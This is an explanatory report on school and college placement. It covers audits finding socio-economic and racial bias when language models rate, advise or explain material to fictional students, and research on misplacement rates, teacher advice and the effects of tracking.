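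Among the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the smallest differences overall. Its average rating differed significantly from the control only for working-class students, although averaging across decisions can hide gaps in opposite directions. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gap between rich and poor students. Facts about a student generally reduced the effect of labels, but DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2 still rated labelled students 0.29 points above the control when given neutral grades and attendance.

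The other three models were GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek Chat v3.2 and Gemini Flash 3.5. OpenAI has since superseded GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano with its GPT-6 series, and Google has superseded Gemini Flash 3.5 with Gemini 4. The six models differed so much that a school could not assume a newer one would behave like any of them.

### Advice about universities

Students may also ask a model for advice themselves. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) simulated 360 students from 40 countries who wanted to apply for a master's degree. Each student stated a gender, a nationality and a "high-class", "moderate-class" or "low-class" financial background, then asked for three universities where they had a good chance of acceptance. The basic request included no grades.

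The researchers scored each suggested university by its place in the QS World University Rankings. The top university scored 1, while unranked universities and those ranked 1,200th or lower scored 0. All three models suggested more prestigious universities to richer students.

| Average reputation score | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-class | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
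| Moderate-class | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Low-class | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Mistral's drop from 0.96 to 0.57 corresponds to a fall from about 44th place to about 514th, though suggestions of unranked universities may account for part of the drop. Llama's drop was much smaller. When the request included only economic class, Llama's most frequent suggestion was Oxford for high-class students and Edinburgh for low-class ones, both highly regarded universities.

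Shailya and colleagues object that the models steer poorer students away from top universities that might offer them scholarships. Some difference in the recommendations could be sensible, since a student who mentions money may well want somewhere affordable. But the students had asked about their chance of acceptance, and a lower ranking does not make a university cheaper.

More detail did not always help. When the request described a strong record in engineering, the models still made many suggestions in social policy to women and transgender students. All three were small models from 2024, so the results may be a poor guide to how the largest current models would answer.

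Another audit found a preference for disadvantaged students. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, generated 30,000 fictional applications to American colleges and asked four small open models to admit or reject each one. Among applicants with similar academic records, the odds of admission were 1.86 to 5.87 times as high for those who qualified for a low-income fee waiver, depending on the model. That would raise a 20% chance of admission to between 32% and 59%. Applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college had a similar advantage. When the researchers asked the models to give reasons, these preferences generally weakened but kept the same direction.

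The contrast may arise partly because the two tasks give the model different information. An application with a fee waiver also contains grades, test scores and activities, and American admissions officers often read hardship as context for those achievements. A bare request for university suggestions includes no achievements. Whatever the reason, the same kind of fact about a family can raise a model's rating in one task and lower it in another, so a school would have to test the exact question it planned to ask.

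Some advising tools have passed small tests for demographic bias. *From Interests to Insights* (2024) describes a course recommender built on a language model. Its top three suggestions were the same for every demographic group tested, but lower down the list it recommended a highly technical maths course more often to women than to men, the reverse of the usual stereotype. The paper suggests that sensitivity to small changes in wording may explain this difference better than a learned social bias. *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (Kartholy and Panchal, 2025) found no stereotyped answers from its chatbot but warns that the sample was small.

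### Different teaching without a different track

A language model can also give students easier or harder work without anyone making a placement decision. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain maths and science problems to fictional Indian and American students. The students' profiles listed facts such as income, disability and type of college, but no marks. All four models wrote more complex explanations for high-income students. On one set of problems, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged a grade 11.2 reading level for high-income American students and 10.6 for low-income ones. Race and caste mostly had no significant effect.

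Reading level measures the length of words and sentences, not the difficulty of the maths, and a simpler explanation may be better. But a simpler explanation can also leave out material. In one example, two fictional students asked about the same electric circuit. The model gave the student from an elite college a full solution. It began the disabled, low-income student's explanation with definitions and reached the length limit before the advanced steps.

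Studies differ on which background details affect models most. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) found income among the largest sources of difference in older models, though some of the differences ran against stereotype. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) measured what five AI tutors did in conversation, such as whether they identified a mistake or gave away the answer. Telling the tutor about a student's first language or immigrant background produced larger gaps than telling it about gender or income. More capable tutors were not more even-handed. Another language model played the student, so the study could not measure whether anyone learned less.

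Favourable feedback can put students at a disadvantage, because a student who gets only praise has less to work with when revising. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 real essays by eighth graders (about age thirteen), changing only the description of the writer. When the description mentioned race, a learning disability or a need for help with English, the feedback on the same essay often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers gave a name instead of an explicit label. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, which are all old now.

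Students' names did seem to affect the recommendations in a test of AI products that teachers use. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) covers a study by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families and schools. Its researchers asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for a plan to help a struggling reader who behaved aggressively. They ran the same request 50 times with names common among White Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans. The plans for students with Black-sounding names were more punitive overall. Each plan could look reasonable alone, so a teacher who requested only one would have been unlikely to notice the bias.

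Both companies told Chalkbeat that they could not reproduce the result, but Google turned off its shortcut for generating such plans while it tested further. MagicSchool said it already tells teachers not to enter names. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use AI for behaviour plans or for the individual education plans that American schools write for disabled students, because these documents should draw on many sources over a long period and the tools work from limited information.

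### Whether schools place students this way

There appears to be no documented case of a school using a general language model to decide students' tracks. The nearest example is Timely, a timetabling tool that an interviewee described to Education Week (2025). It uses AI to assign students to classes, but it aims to balance special and general education students within each class, which is closer to the opposite of tracking. Houston's school district planned to use ChatGPT to help teachers comply with special education rules, according to Disability Scoop's *Schools To Use ChatGPT For Special Education Compliance* (2025). A school counsellor interviewed by Education Week (2024) recommended using AI to draft letters of recommendation, which can affect where a student goes next but do not assign a track.

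The evidence on language models and placement comes from fictional students, who never take the course, so nobody can tell whether a rating of 2 or 3 was correct or how many students a model would misplace. Equal ratings across backgrounds would not show that a model is accurate, because a model that gave every student a 3 would show no bias and still be useless for placement. The experiments also don't show whether a counsellor would follow the advice. Teachers' own recommendations can also favour better-off students, so a fair test would compare the model's advice with theirs on the same real students.

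Real records also seldom describe a student as "affluent" or "working-class". They contain names, addresses and writing samples, and Weissburg and colleagues point out that a model can often infer background from these. Names had weaker effects than explicit labels in the essay experiment, which suggests that tests using explicit labels may overstate what would happen with ordinary records, but the test of behaviour plans suggests the opposite.

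The risk may be greater in teachers' informal use of chatbots than in official decisions. About a third of American teachers use AI at least weekly, according to a survey cited by Chalkbeat. A teacher who describes a student in two sentences and asks a chatbot which course would suit them gives it little more information than the least detailed vignettes did, and those vignettes produced the widest gaps between recommendations for rich and poor students. If the teacher then recommends the easier course, the school will record this as the teacher's own judgement.

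## How often students are put in the wrong track

Colleges can judge whether a placement was wrong in several ways. A college could ask whether the student already knows the material the harder course builds on, whether the student would pass that course if admitted, or which track would leave the student better off in the end. These standards often lead to different judgments, so a misplacement rate means little without the standard used to calculate it.

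### Ready, able to pass, or likely to gain

Suppose Cara has forgotten most of her algebra. She has a 40% chance of passing college-level maths if she starts it now, but only a 25% chance of ever passing it if she starts in a remedial course, because many students drop out along the way. A college that placed students by whether they are ready, or by whether they would probably pass, would send her to the remedial course. But that would lower her chance of passing college-level maths by 15 percentage points. If the standard were instead how much she gains, sending her there would be underplacement, unless the harm of a likely failure outweighs the better odds.

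The share of students counted as misplaced also depends on the definition of success. *Improving the Targeting of Treatment* (Scott-Clayton, Crosta and Belfield, 2012) gives an example in which 45% of the students exactly at a maths cutoff would earn a B or better in the college-level course, 62% a C or better, and 74% at least a pass. If the college puts them all in remedial maths, it underplaces 45% of them when success means a B or better, but 74% when it means a pass. Two related studies of the same colleges found that placement tests sorted roughly 60% to 80% of students correctly when success meant a B or better, but only 36% to 50% when it meant a pass.

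Remedial placement may rarely be right if the standard is whether students benefit from it. Bergman and colleagues estimate from their trial in New York that only 10% of students benefit from remediation in maths and 6% in English.

Ichino and colleagues judge placement by whether a pupil can finish the track. Among Dutch pupils who had a harder track to move up to, 42% in one year and 43% in the next scored high enough for their teacher to reconsider the first advice. A high score suggests underplacement but doesn't establish it, so they also looked at which tracks pupils near the cutoffs eventually finished. About 26% would have finished a harder track than the teacher first advised, whatever the final advice. At least another 4% would have done so only if the teacher had raised the advice. The total share who could have finished a harder track may be anywhere from 31% to 94%, because nobody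 can observe how pupils who stayed in a lower track would have done in a higher one.

### How much error a noisy score must produce

Even when everyone agrees on the standard, a noisy measure will misplace some students. If a school splits students at the median, and both the measure and students' true standing follow a bell curve, the share it misplaces depends only on the correlation *c* between the two:

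misplaced share = arccos(*c*) ÷ π

Here arccos(*c*) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is *c*.

| Correlation between measure and true standing | Share misplaced |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.89 | 15% |
| 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.00 | 50% |

The formula comes from geometry. Let *T* be a student's true standing and *M* the measure, both in standard deviations from the median. Then *M* = *c* × *T* + √(1 − *c*²) × *N*, where *N* is noise unrelated to *T*. On a graph with *T* on one axis and *N* on the other, students are spread equally densely in every direction from the centre. One line through the centre separates students who belong in the higher track from those who don't. A second line, at an angle of arccos(*c*) to the first, separates measured scores above the median from those below it. The misplaced students lie in the two opposite wedges between the lines,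 which together take up arccos(*c*) ÷ π of the circle. The wedges are the same size, so half of these students are underplaced and half overplaced.

A good school test does fairly well by this formula. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen, 2024) estimates that the test Dutch pupils take at the end of fifth grade has a reliability of 0.88 to 0.90, similar to that of the SAT. A test's correlation with the true level is the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.89 gives a correlation of about 0.94 and misplaces about 11% of pupils. Two such tests would correlate at 0.89, so about 15% of pupils would land on the other side of the median if they took a second, equally good test.

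Most of these errors involve students close to the cutoff. On a test with a reliability of 0.89, a student whose true level is at the 60th percentile has about a 24% chance of scoring below the median, compared with about 0.2% for a student at the 84th percentile.

The formula covers how accurately a test measures a student's level, but colleges want to predict how students will do in a later course, which is harder. Scott-Clayton and colleagues cite correlations of 0.23 to 0.29 between scores on the ACCUPLACER, a widely used American placement test, and success in college maths, and 0.10 to 0.19 for reading and writing. With these correlations, the formula implies that a median split misplaces more than 40% of students. This estimate is probably too high, because researchers can calculate the correlations only for students who scored high enough to enter the course, and excluding low scores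 weakens a correlation.

### Severe errors in college placement

Scott-Clayton and colleagues counted only severe errors, to avoid arguments about borderline students. They called a student severely underplaced if the college required a remedial course but the student would have earned a B or better in the college-level one, and severely overplaced if the college admitted the student to the college-level course but the student would fail it.

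The researchers used records from a large urban system of six community colleges, with nearly 70,000 new students, and a statewide system of about 50 colleges, with 49,000. They built a model using students who went straight into college-level courses, predicting their grades from test scores, high school records, race and gender. They then applied it to everyone with the necessary records, including students in remedial courses, and averaged the predicted chances of a severe error. The last column of the table shows the results of using high school records instead of placement tests, with about the same share of students in remedial courses. Some totals differ from the sum of their parts by 0.1 because of rounding.

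| System, test and subject | Severely underplaced | Severely overplaced | Total | Total using high school records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, COMPASS, maths | 18.5% | 5.3% | 23.9% | 22.9% |
| Urban, COMPASS, English | 28.9% | 4.5% | 33.4% | 29.4% |
| Statewide, COMPASS, maths | 28.4% | 5.8% | 34.2% | 26.9% |
| Statewide, COMPASS, English | 17.3% | 8.8% | 26.2% | 19.6% |
| Statewide, ACCUPLACER, maths | 14.3% | 12.3% | 26.6% | 18.9% |
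| Statewide, ACCUPLACER, English | 27.8% | 5.6% | 33.5% | 26.9% |

Underplacement was the more common error in every row. In the urban colleges, about 36% of the students whose test scores put them in remedial English would probably have earned a B or better in the ordinary course. The tests were short, usually less than half an hour for each part, and a COMPASS algebra score could rest on as few as eight questions. High school grades build up over years and may also reflect effort, but placement by high school records still left about a fifth to nearly a third of students severely misplaced. The tests and the records therefore both miss much of what determines a college grade.

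These rates are predictions, because the students in remedial courses had not taken the college-level course first. The researchers repeated the analysis without students far below the cutoffs, for whom the predictions were least reliable. Overplacement then made up a larger share of the errors, but the total error rate usually changed little, and using high school records still led to fewer severe errors than using the tests.

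More accurate placement did not help every group equally. In English at the urban colleges, the tests severely underplaced 32% of women and 25% of men, and using high school records narrowed that gap. But with the number of remedial places held roughly constant, switching to high school records would have cut Black students' share of college-level English classes from 31% to 15%. The rate of severe placement errors among Black students would have risen slightly, from 28.8% to 30.3%. Using tests and high school records together would have made the change in who got into the classes smaller, but would not have eliminated it.

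In the urban colleges, any maths test cutoff between the 55th and 85th percentiles gave a severe error rate of 24% to 25%, although the higher cutoffs sent far more students to remedial courses. In English, the colleges could have minimised severe errors with the test by admitting almost everyone to college-level courses. Scott-Clayton and colleagues infer that colleges consider it worse to place a student too high than too low. One possible reason is that teachers see students fail but can't see which students in remedial courses would have earned a B in a college-level course. Remedial courses may also be cheaper to run. In Ohio, they cost two-year colleges 9% less than college-level courses.

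### Maths sets in England

Schools also place students in sets that don't match their test scores. Connolly, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *The misallocation of students to academic sets in maths*, studied 9,301 pupils in their first year at 46 English secondary schools. They compared each pupil's maths set with the one the pupil would have entered based only on national test scores from the end of primary school. If a school had 90 places in its top set, for example, those places would have gone to the 90 highest scorers. They excluded 508 pupils whose tied scores put them on a boundary between sets. Of the remaining 8,271, 15.7% were in a higher set than their scores implied and 15.5% were in a lower one, for a total of 31.2%.

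The total doesn't establish that schools chose badly, because it counts mismatches with past attainment, which aren't necessarily mistakes. Some secondary schools use their own, more recent tests, and many teachers distrust the primary results because they suspect primary schools of teaching to the test. Noise could also account for a total this large. If two tests correlate at 0.89 and a school has four sets of equal size, more than a third of pupils will be placed in a different set depending on which test the school uses.

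The pattern by ethnicity is stronger evidence of a problem. Black pupils had 2.4 times the odds of White pupils of being in too low a set, and Asian pupils had 1.7 times the odds. If 14% of White pupils were in too low a set, an odds ratio of 2.4 would imply that about 28% of comparable Black pupils were too. Girls had 1.5 times the odds of boys. Pupils who had ever qualified for free school meals, a rough sign of low family income, had only 1.2 times the odds of other pupils, and they were about as likely as other pupils to be in too high a set.

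Test noise does not explain the ethnic pattern well. The group-mean formula implies that noise alone could produce a gap like this, because a school that used a newer test would move down more pupils from lower-scoring groups. But Asian pupils had slightly higher primary scores than White pupils on average, so noise should have moved them up. Free-meal pupils were further behind other pupils than Black pupils were behind White pupils, yet their odds of being in too low a set were barely raised.

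Schools might have had other relevant information about these pupils, and the estimates are imprecise. Missing records limited the analysis to 4,609 pupils, and fewer than 400 in the whole sample were Black. Differences between schools accounted for about 27% of the variation in whether pupils were in the wrong set, so some schools followed the primary scores much more closely than others.

### Teachers' advice at equal scores

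In countries where teachers recommend a secondary school track, researchers have often found that teachers recommend lower tracks for children from poorer families than for richer children with the same test scores. *Are tracking recommendations biased?* (Batruch, Geven and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 studies and concluded that teachers' recommendations are biased against pupils of low socio-economic status. *Track recommendation bias* (Timmermans, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) examined Dutch recommendations from 1995 to 2014 for bias by class, gender and migration background.

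Inconsistent procedures may play a part. *Tracking Procedures and Criteria and the SES Bias in Teacher Track Recommendations* (2025), a survey experiment with 221 teachers in 69 Dutch schools, found that teachers in the same school had different interpretations of its procedure for giving advice. In a factsheet on the 2023 review, the University of Zurich's Jacobs Center suggests that holding teachers accountable for their advice may help.

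But teachers may give different advice to students with equal scores without being biased. Ana and Ben, the two invented students who both scored 100, had estimated true levels of 99 and 101. A teacher who has watched both for a year may have noticed that Ben usually does a little better. If the teacher recommends a higher track for Ben, a researcher who compares only their test scores will count the difference as bias.

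Van Huizen and colleagues measured how much of the Dutch gap arises in this way, using records of 148,019 pupils in 3,295 schools. Among pupils with the same test score, one standard deviation more parental income (about €38,000 a year) went with a 2.8 percentage point higher chance of advice for HAVO or VWO, the tracks that lead to higher education. To find the part due to noise, they multiplied the effect of test scores on advice by the difference in scores that goes with income, then adjusted for the test's reliability, *r*:

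part due to noise = effect of scores on advice × score difference × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

With a reliability of 0.88, noise explains 0.381 × 0.229 × 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.2 percentage points of the original 2.8, leaving 1.6. Across all the methods used, noise explained 35% to 43% of the gap. The correction can matter more elsewhere. In three studies of grading in Brazil and the United States, which van Huizen and colleagues cite, racial or other gaps shrank substantially or even reversed after a correction for noise.

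The remaining 1.6 to 1.8 points could be bias, or they could reflect information that the test misses. Dutch teachers are supposed to consider motivation, attitude to school and behaviour as well as scores. A teacher may also expect a richer child to get more help at home and so be more likely to finish a hard track. Whether that counts as bias depends on what the advice is for. The expected help is relevant if the advice is meant to predict who will finish, but using it is unfair if the advice is meant to reward what the child can do now.

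In either case, most of the gap between richer and poorer pupils comes from their scores. The study's figures imply that, without adjustment for scores, the same step in income goes with an 11.5-point higher chance of advice for HAVO or VWO. Removing all teacher bias would therefore leave most of the gap, because richer pupils already do better at school when teachers give their advice.

Teachers' judgement can also matter before a child has a test score, if the child needs a referral to be tested. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students in gifted education*, studied a large American school district that had relied on parents and teachers to refer children for its gifted programme. When the district began screening every child in second grade (about age seven), with the same entry standard, the shares of poor, Black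 and Hispanic children who entered the programme rose considerably. The referral system had missed children who met the standard. Testing more children will also let in a few who meet the standard by luck, and meeting it does not guarantee that a child will gain from the programme.

### Why equally accurate forecasts can make unequal mistakes

If a college replaces referrals and advice with a forecast that is equally accurate for two groups, its mistakes can still fall mainly on one of them. A forecast is calibrated if students pass at the rate it predicts, so 80% of the students with a forecast of 80% would pass. Suppose each group has 100 students, every forecast is either 80% or 40%, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both groups. The college's cutoff is 60%.

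| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a forecast of 80%, placed in the higher track | 80 | 20 |
| Students with a forecast of 40%, placed in the lower track | 20 | 80 |
| Students who would pass the higher course | 64 + 8 = 72 | 16 + 32 = 48 |
| Share of those students whom the college underplaces | 8 of 72 (11%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Students who would fail the higher course | 16 + 12 = 28 | 4 + 48 = 52 |
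| Share of those students whom the college overplaces | 16 of 28 (57%) | 4 of 52 (8%) |

A student in group B who could pass is six times as likely to end up in the lower track as an equally capable student in group A. This happens even though the college treats students with the same forecast alike and the forecasts are right on average. Most of group B's capable students are among the many students with a 40% forecast, most of whom would fail, and the college can't tell which of them would pass.

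The college could give group B a lower cutoff. To reduce its underplacement rate to 11%, it would have to admit about 67 of the 80 students with a forecast of 40%, and about 40 of those would fail. It would also place students with the same forecast differently because of their group. When the groups would pass at different rates and the forecasts are imperfect, a college generally has to choose between treating students with the same forecast alike and making each kind of mistake equally often in both groups.

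Better information can reduce placement mistakes. Suppose a second test divides group B's 80 uncertain students into 40 with a 70% chance of passing and 40 with a 10% chance. With the same cutoff of 60%, the college now underplaces 4 of the 48 capable students instead of 32. It overplaces 16 students instead of 4, but its total mistakes in group B fall from 36 to 20.

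## What a lower placement does to a student

A lower placement gives a student different material, teachers and classmates, and a different rank in the class. Teachers may expect less of the student, and some later courses may no longer be open to them. Some of these changes can help. A student who was lost in the harder class may be able to follow an easier one, and may rise from near the bottom of the class to near the top.

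### What lower tracks teach

Jeannie Oakes's *Keeping Track* (1985) draws on surveys and classroom observations from 25 American secondary schools. High-track English classes read literature and wrote essays, while low-track classes practised basic reading in workbooks and learned to fill in forms. In maths, high-track classes studied mathematical ideas, while low-track classes repeated arithmetic. Teachers of high-track classes spent more of the lesson teaching and set more homework.

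These observations don't establish that the lower track caused students to learn less. Its students were already behind, and some probably needed the arithmetic. But a student who didn't need it would have got the same workbooks as the rest of the track, and would have fallen further behind the higher track because they were never taught its material.

A lower track can also close off later courses, even for a student who learns a lot in it, as the Sequoia district's maths sequence could. Van Huizen and colleagues explain that in the Netherlands, the VWO track takes six years and gives access to university, while HAVO takes five and prepares students for other colleges. The vocational tracks take four years and lead to further vocational education.

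### Classmates and rank

Hungary assigns students to secondary schools through a central system, which provides some evidence on the effects of placement. Bach, Klein and McNamara (2024), in *Access, Achievements, and Aspirations*, found that attending the highest track had noticeably raised students' test scores and university aspirations after two years. The benefit did not depend on students' family background or earlier achievement. McNamara and Klein (2025) conclude in a policy brief that classmates' academic ability has only a limited effect on results, and that their behaviour matters more. If so, most of the benefit of the highest track probably comes from something other than clever classmates, such as the syllabus or the teaching.

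Strong classmates can even be a disadvantage. In Amsterdam, students who qualify for the highest track can take it at an elite school that offers nothing else, or at a comprehensive school that also offers other tracks. Popular elite schools admit students by lottery, so winners and losers are alike on average. Oosterbeek, Ruijs and de Wolf (2020) found that elite schools raised the achievement of the strongest students but lowered the achievement of those who had barely qualified. Ranking near the bottom may have discouraged the weaker students, or the lessons may have moved too fast for them.

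Cotofan, Diris and Schils, in *The Heterogeneous Effects of Early Track Assignment on Cognitive and Non-cognitive Skills*, compared students on either side of schools' own admission thresholds. Attending the higher track made no difference to their cognitive results. But students who were old for their year became more persevering and emotionally stable in the higher track, perhaps because they had to work harder to keep up.

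A student near a cutoff may therefore gain from the higher track in one system and gain nothing, or lose, in another. In Amsterdam, both kinds of school taught the weaker students in the highest track, so the result there does not mean that these students belonged in a lower one.

### Teachers' expectations

Critics of tracking also blame low expectations in the bottom sets. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* points out that low expectations could lower results by leading teachers to give more time and attention to other students.

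In 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson tested the effect of teachers' expectations. They gave the pupils of one school a disguised IQ test, then told the teachers that about 20% of them were likely to be "spurters" that year. They had actually picked those pupils at random. When they later retested everyone, the supposed spurters had gained significantly more than the others, according to Learning Spy's *20 psychological principles for teachers #11 Expectations*. This was Merton's loop in its original form, though it worked in the pupils' favour.

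Only slightly more than a third of later attempts to repeat the result found a significant effect. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) reports that Rosenthal found no effect when he tried again at a school in another part of the country.

Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed this research in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* and concluded that the effects are real but usually small, with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. If a teacher's expectation rose by one standard deviation, the student's result would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. A rise of 0.15 would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The effects do not build up much from year to year, but they may be stronger for students from stigmatised groups.

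Jussim and Harber add that teachers' expectations may predict results mainly because they are accurate. A teacher who expects a student to fail algebra may have noticed that the student can't yet handle fractions. If the student then fails, the expectation may not have contributed to the failure.

The size of the effect also depends on what else the teacher knows. Stephen Raudenbush's 1984 review of 18 experiments found larger effects when teachers had known the pupils only briefly before receiving the false information. Teachers often receive placement scores under similar conditions, at the start of a course and before seeing any of the student's work.

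Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang looked for longer-lasting effects in *Teacher Expectations Matter* (2020), using the same national survey of American tenth graders that Gándara and colleagues used to build their prediction models. The survey had asked two teachers of each student how far they expected the student to go in education. When the teachers disagreed, the student's ability alone could not explain the difference, so the researchers used these disagreements to separate the effect of an expectation from its accuracy. They estimated that a 10% rise in a teacher's expectation that a student will complete college raises the student's actual chance by about 1.2%, for example from 50% to 50.6%.

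That effect is small, but it means accurate prediction could have a drawback. Teachers in the survey were too optimistic on average, and white teachers were less optimistic about Black students. Giving every teacher an accurate score would remove the racial gap in optimism, but if optimism helps students finish college, it could also lower the number who do.

### A trial in which the lower group gained

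In a large trial in Kenya, pupils placed in the lower group gained from tracking, though critics of tracking expect them to lose. *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2010) reports on 121 primary schools that each had money to hire an extra teacher and split first grade into two classes. In 61 schools, pupils were assigned to the classes at random. The other 60 put the half with higher initial achievement in one class and the rest in the other. After 18 months, pupils in the tracking schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than pupils in the other schools. Pupils at all levels of initial achievement benefited, and the gain was still there a year after the programme ended.

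Duflo and colleagues explain this with a model of what a pupil learns. In simplified form:

result = starting level + effect of classmates + (teacher's effort × match between lesson and pupil)

A pupil learns less from a lesson the further it is from their own level, and nothing if it is too far. Tracking deprives a weaker pupil of strong classmates, which lowers achievement, but it also lets the teacher aim the lesson at weaker pupils, which raises achievement. Suppose that weaker classmates lower a pupil's achievement by 0.10 standard deviations and better-matched lessons raise it by 0.25. The pupil then ends up 0.15 standard deviations ahead. Weaker pupils are especially likely to gain from tracking if the teacher of a mixed class would have had reasons to aim lessons at the strongest pupils.

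The most relevant comparison for placement was between pupils just below the middle of the initial ranking, who became the strongest in a weak class, and pupils just above it, who became the weakest in a strong class. The two groups did about equally well. The lower placement did no measurable harm because the teaching suited those pupils well enough to make up for the loss of stronger classmates.

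But the trial lacked several things that critics object to. The researchers assigned teachers to classes at random, so schools could not give the better teacher to the stronger class. Both classes followed the same curriculum, and placement in either didn't rule out any later course. The pupils were also beginners, in schools where a single class could contain children at very different levels. The trial is good evidence that grouping children by attainment need not hurt the lower group, but it doesn't show what happens when that group also gets a weaker teacher and a reduced syllabus.

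### Separate classes for high achievers

Tracking can also help students from disadvantaged groups by giving them access to a higher track. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Can Tracking Raise the Test Scores of High-Ability Minority Students?*, studied a large urban American school district that opened a separate fourth- or fifth-grade class whenever a school had at least one gifted child in that grade. Most schools had only a handful of gifted children, so they gave most of the places to the other students with the highest scores on the previous year's state tests.

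Black and Hispanic children who got these places gained about 0.5 standard deviations in reading and maths in fourth grade, enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. The places had little effect on White children, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Tracking the Gifted Boosts High-Achieving Minorities* (2016).

Better teachers and stronger classmates could explain only about a tenth of the gains of the Black and Hispanic children. Card and Giuliano attribute the rest to a combination of factors, including the separate class reducing the effects of low teacher expectations and pressure from other children not to do well. They reached this explanation largely by ruling out others, so it is less certain than the gain itself. If they are right, expectations may matter more than the small average effects in the experiments imply. This would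 fit Jussim and Harber's suggestion that some stigmatised groups are more sensitive to expectations.

The children who stayed in the ordinary classes did no worse after the high achievers left. A lower placement in this district was therefore a missed opportunity, mainly for Black and Hispanic children who had narrowly failed to get a place. Each school ranked its own pupils, so a child in a low-scoring school did not have to compete with children from the district's strongest schools. A single district-wide cutoff would probably have given fewer places to children in low-scoring schools.

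### When advice fulfils itself

None of these studies shows directly how often a placement is self-fulfilling. Dutch researchers have come closer by asking which track a student would finish after each kind of advice. For example, four invented students might each receive advice for HAVO or the harder VWO track.

| Student | Finishes after HAVO advice | Finishes after VWO advice | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
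| Eva | HAVO | VWO | Helpable |
| Finn | HAVO | HAVO | Always low |
| Noor | VWO | VWO | Always high |
| Sam | VWO | HAVO | Slow starter |

Ichino and colleagues use the first three labels. For helpable students like Eva, the advice is self-fulfilling. Eva will finish whichever track the teacher chooses, so the teacher will seem to have been right. Advice doesn't change where Finn and Noor end up, but bad advice makes them change tracks on the way.

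The fourth group, slow starters, comes from *The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers* (de Ree, Oosterveen and Webbink, 2023). A slow starter is a talented student who is behind at age twelve, catches up in easier lessons, and would have struggled in harder ones. If there are many slow starters, a lower placement can be the better start. Ichino and colleagues assume there are none.

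If a teacher can't tell whether a student is like Eva or Finn, advising the harder track carries fairly low risk, because Finn would drop back, while Eva would miss out if she were advised to take the easier one. But when the student could be like either Eva or Sam, the teacher has no safe choice, because the advice that helps one harms the other.

School records don't show which group a student belongs to, because each student starts in only one track. Eva and Finn look identical if both start and finish in HAVO. De Ree and colleagues found that about 20% of students with HAVO advice had reached VWO four years after starting secondary school, while another 20% had dropped to a vocational track. The students who moved up could be like Noor, whom teachers had placed too low, or like Sam, whom they had placed well.

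The cutoffs on the Dutch test make it possible to estimate the size of the groups. De Ree and colleagues studied the students who started in a harder track only because they had reached the cutoff, between about 4% and 10% of those near it, depending on their first advice. They estimated two shares for this group:

1. The share on the harder track in the fourth year after starting there. This counts students like Eva and Noor.
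2. The share on the harder track in the fourth year after starting on the easier one. This counts students like Noor and Sam.

For four of the five kinds of first advice with usable results, the second share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true share was zero, the group contained nobody like Noor or Sam, and the first share consisted entirely of students like Eva, whom de Ree and colleagues call "trapped in track".

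| First advice and next track up | On the harder track only if they started there | On the easier track either way |
|---|---|---|
| HAVO to VWO | 67% | 33% |
| VMBO-GT (vocational) to HAVO | 51% | 49% |
| VMBO-GT/HAVO (mixed) to HAVO | 98% | 2% |
| VMBO-KL to VMBO-GT (both vocational) | 92% | 8% |

For the fifth kind of advice, mixed HAVO or VWO, the second share was 36%, so the estimates are consistent with between 16% and 52% of the students being trapped.

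These figures describe only students whose test scores were high for the advice they had received and whose starting track changed because of the cutoff, so they don't show that most students in lower Dutch tracks are trapped there. The estimates of the second share are also imprecise. For HAVO students, the data are consistent with a true value as high as 30%, in which case many of the 67% might have reached VWO anyway.

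### Whether test scores improve the advice

Ichino and colleagues followed students for longer, mostly to the end of secondary school, and asked whether test scores help teachers place each group correctly. They compared students who scored at a cutoff with students who scored one point below. Teachers usually kept their original advice even for students at the cutoff. They raised it for 4% to 20% of those students, depending on the track and year, and for 2% or fewer in most groups just below the cutoff.

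Students at the cutoff were 4.4 percentage points more likely to finish a harder track than their teacher had first advised. Raising the advice changes the final track only for helpable students, so this figure is also the share of all students who were helpable and received higher advice because of their score. To express it as a share of the helpable group, Ichino and colleagues divided by the size of that group:

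share of helpable students moved up = 4.4% ÷ share of all students who are helpable

According to the data, between 4.4% and 68% of students can be helped. Dividing 4.4 by 68 gives about 6.5%, so the scores led teachers to move up at least 6% of the students who needed it. Similar calculations give the results for the other groups.

| Group | Extra students with higher advice, per 100 at the cutoff | As a share of the group |
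|---|---|---|
| Helpable | 4.4 | At least 6.5% |
| Always high | 1.5 | About 5.6% |
| Always low | 5.1 | At least 7.3% |

Test scores helped teachers find students who could finish a harder track, but about half of the additional students they moved up could not finish it. Ichino and colleagues suggest that primary school teachers may worry too little about placing students too high because they don't have to deal with the later change of track.

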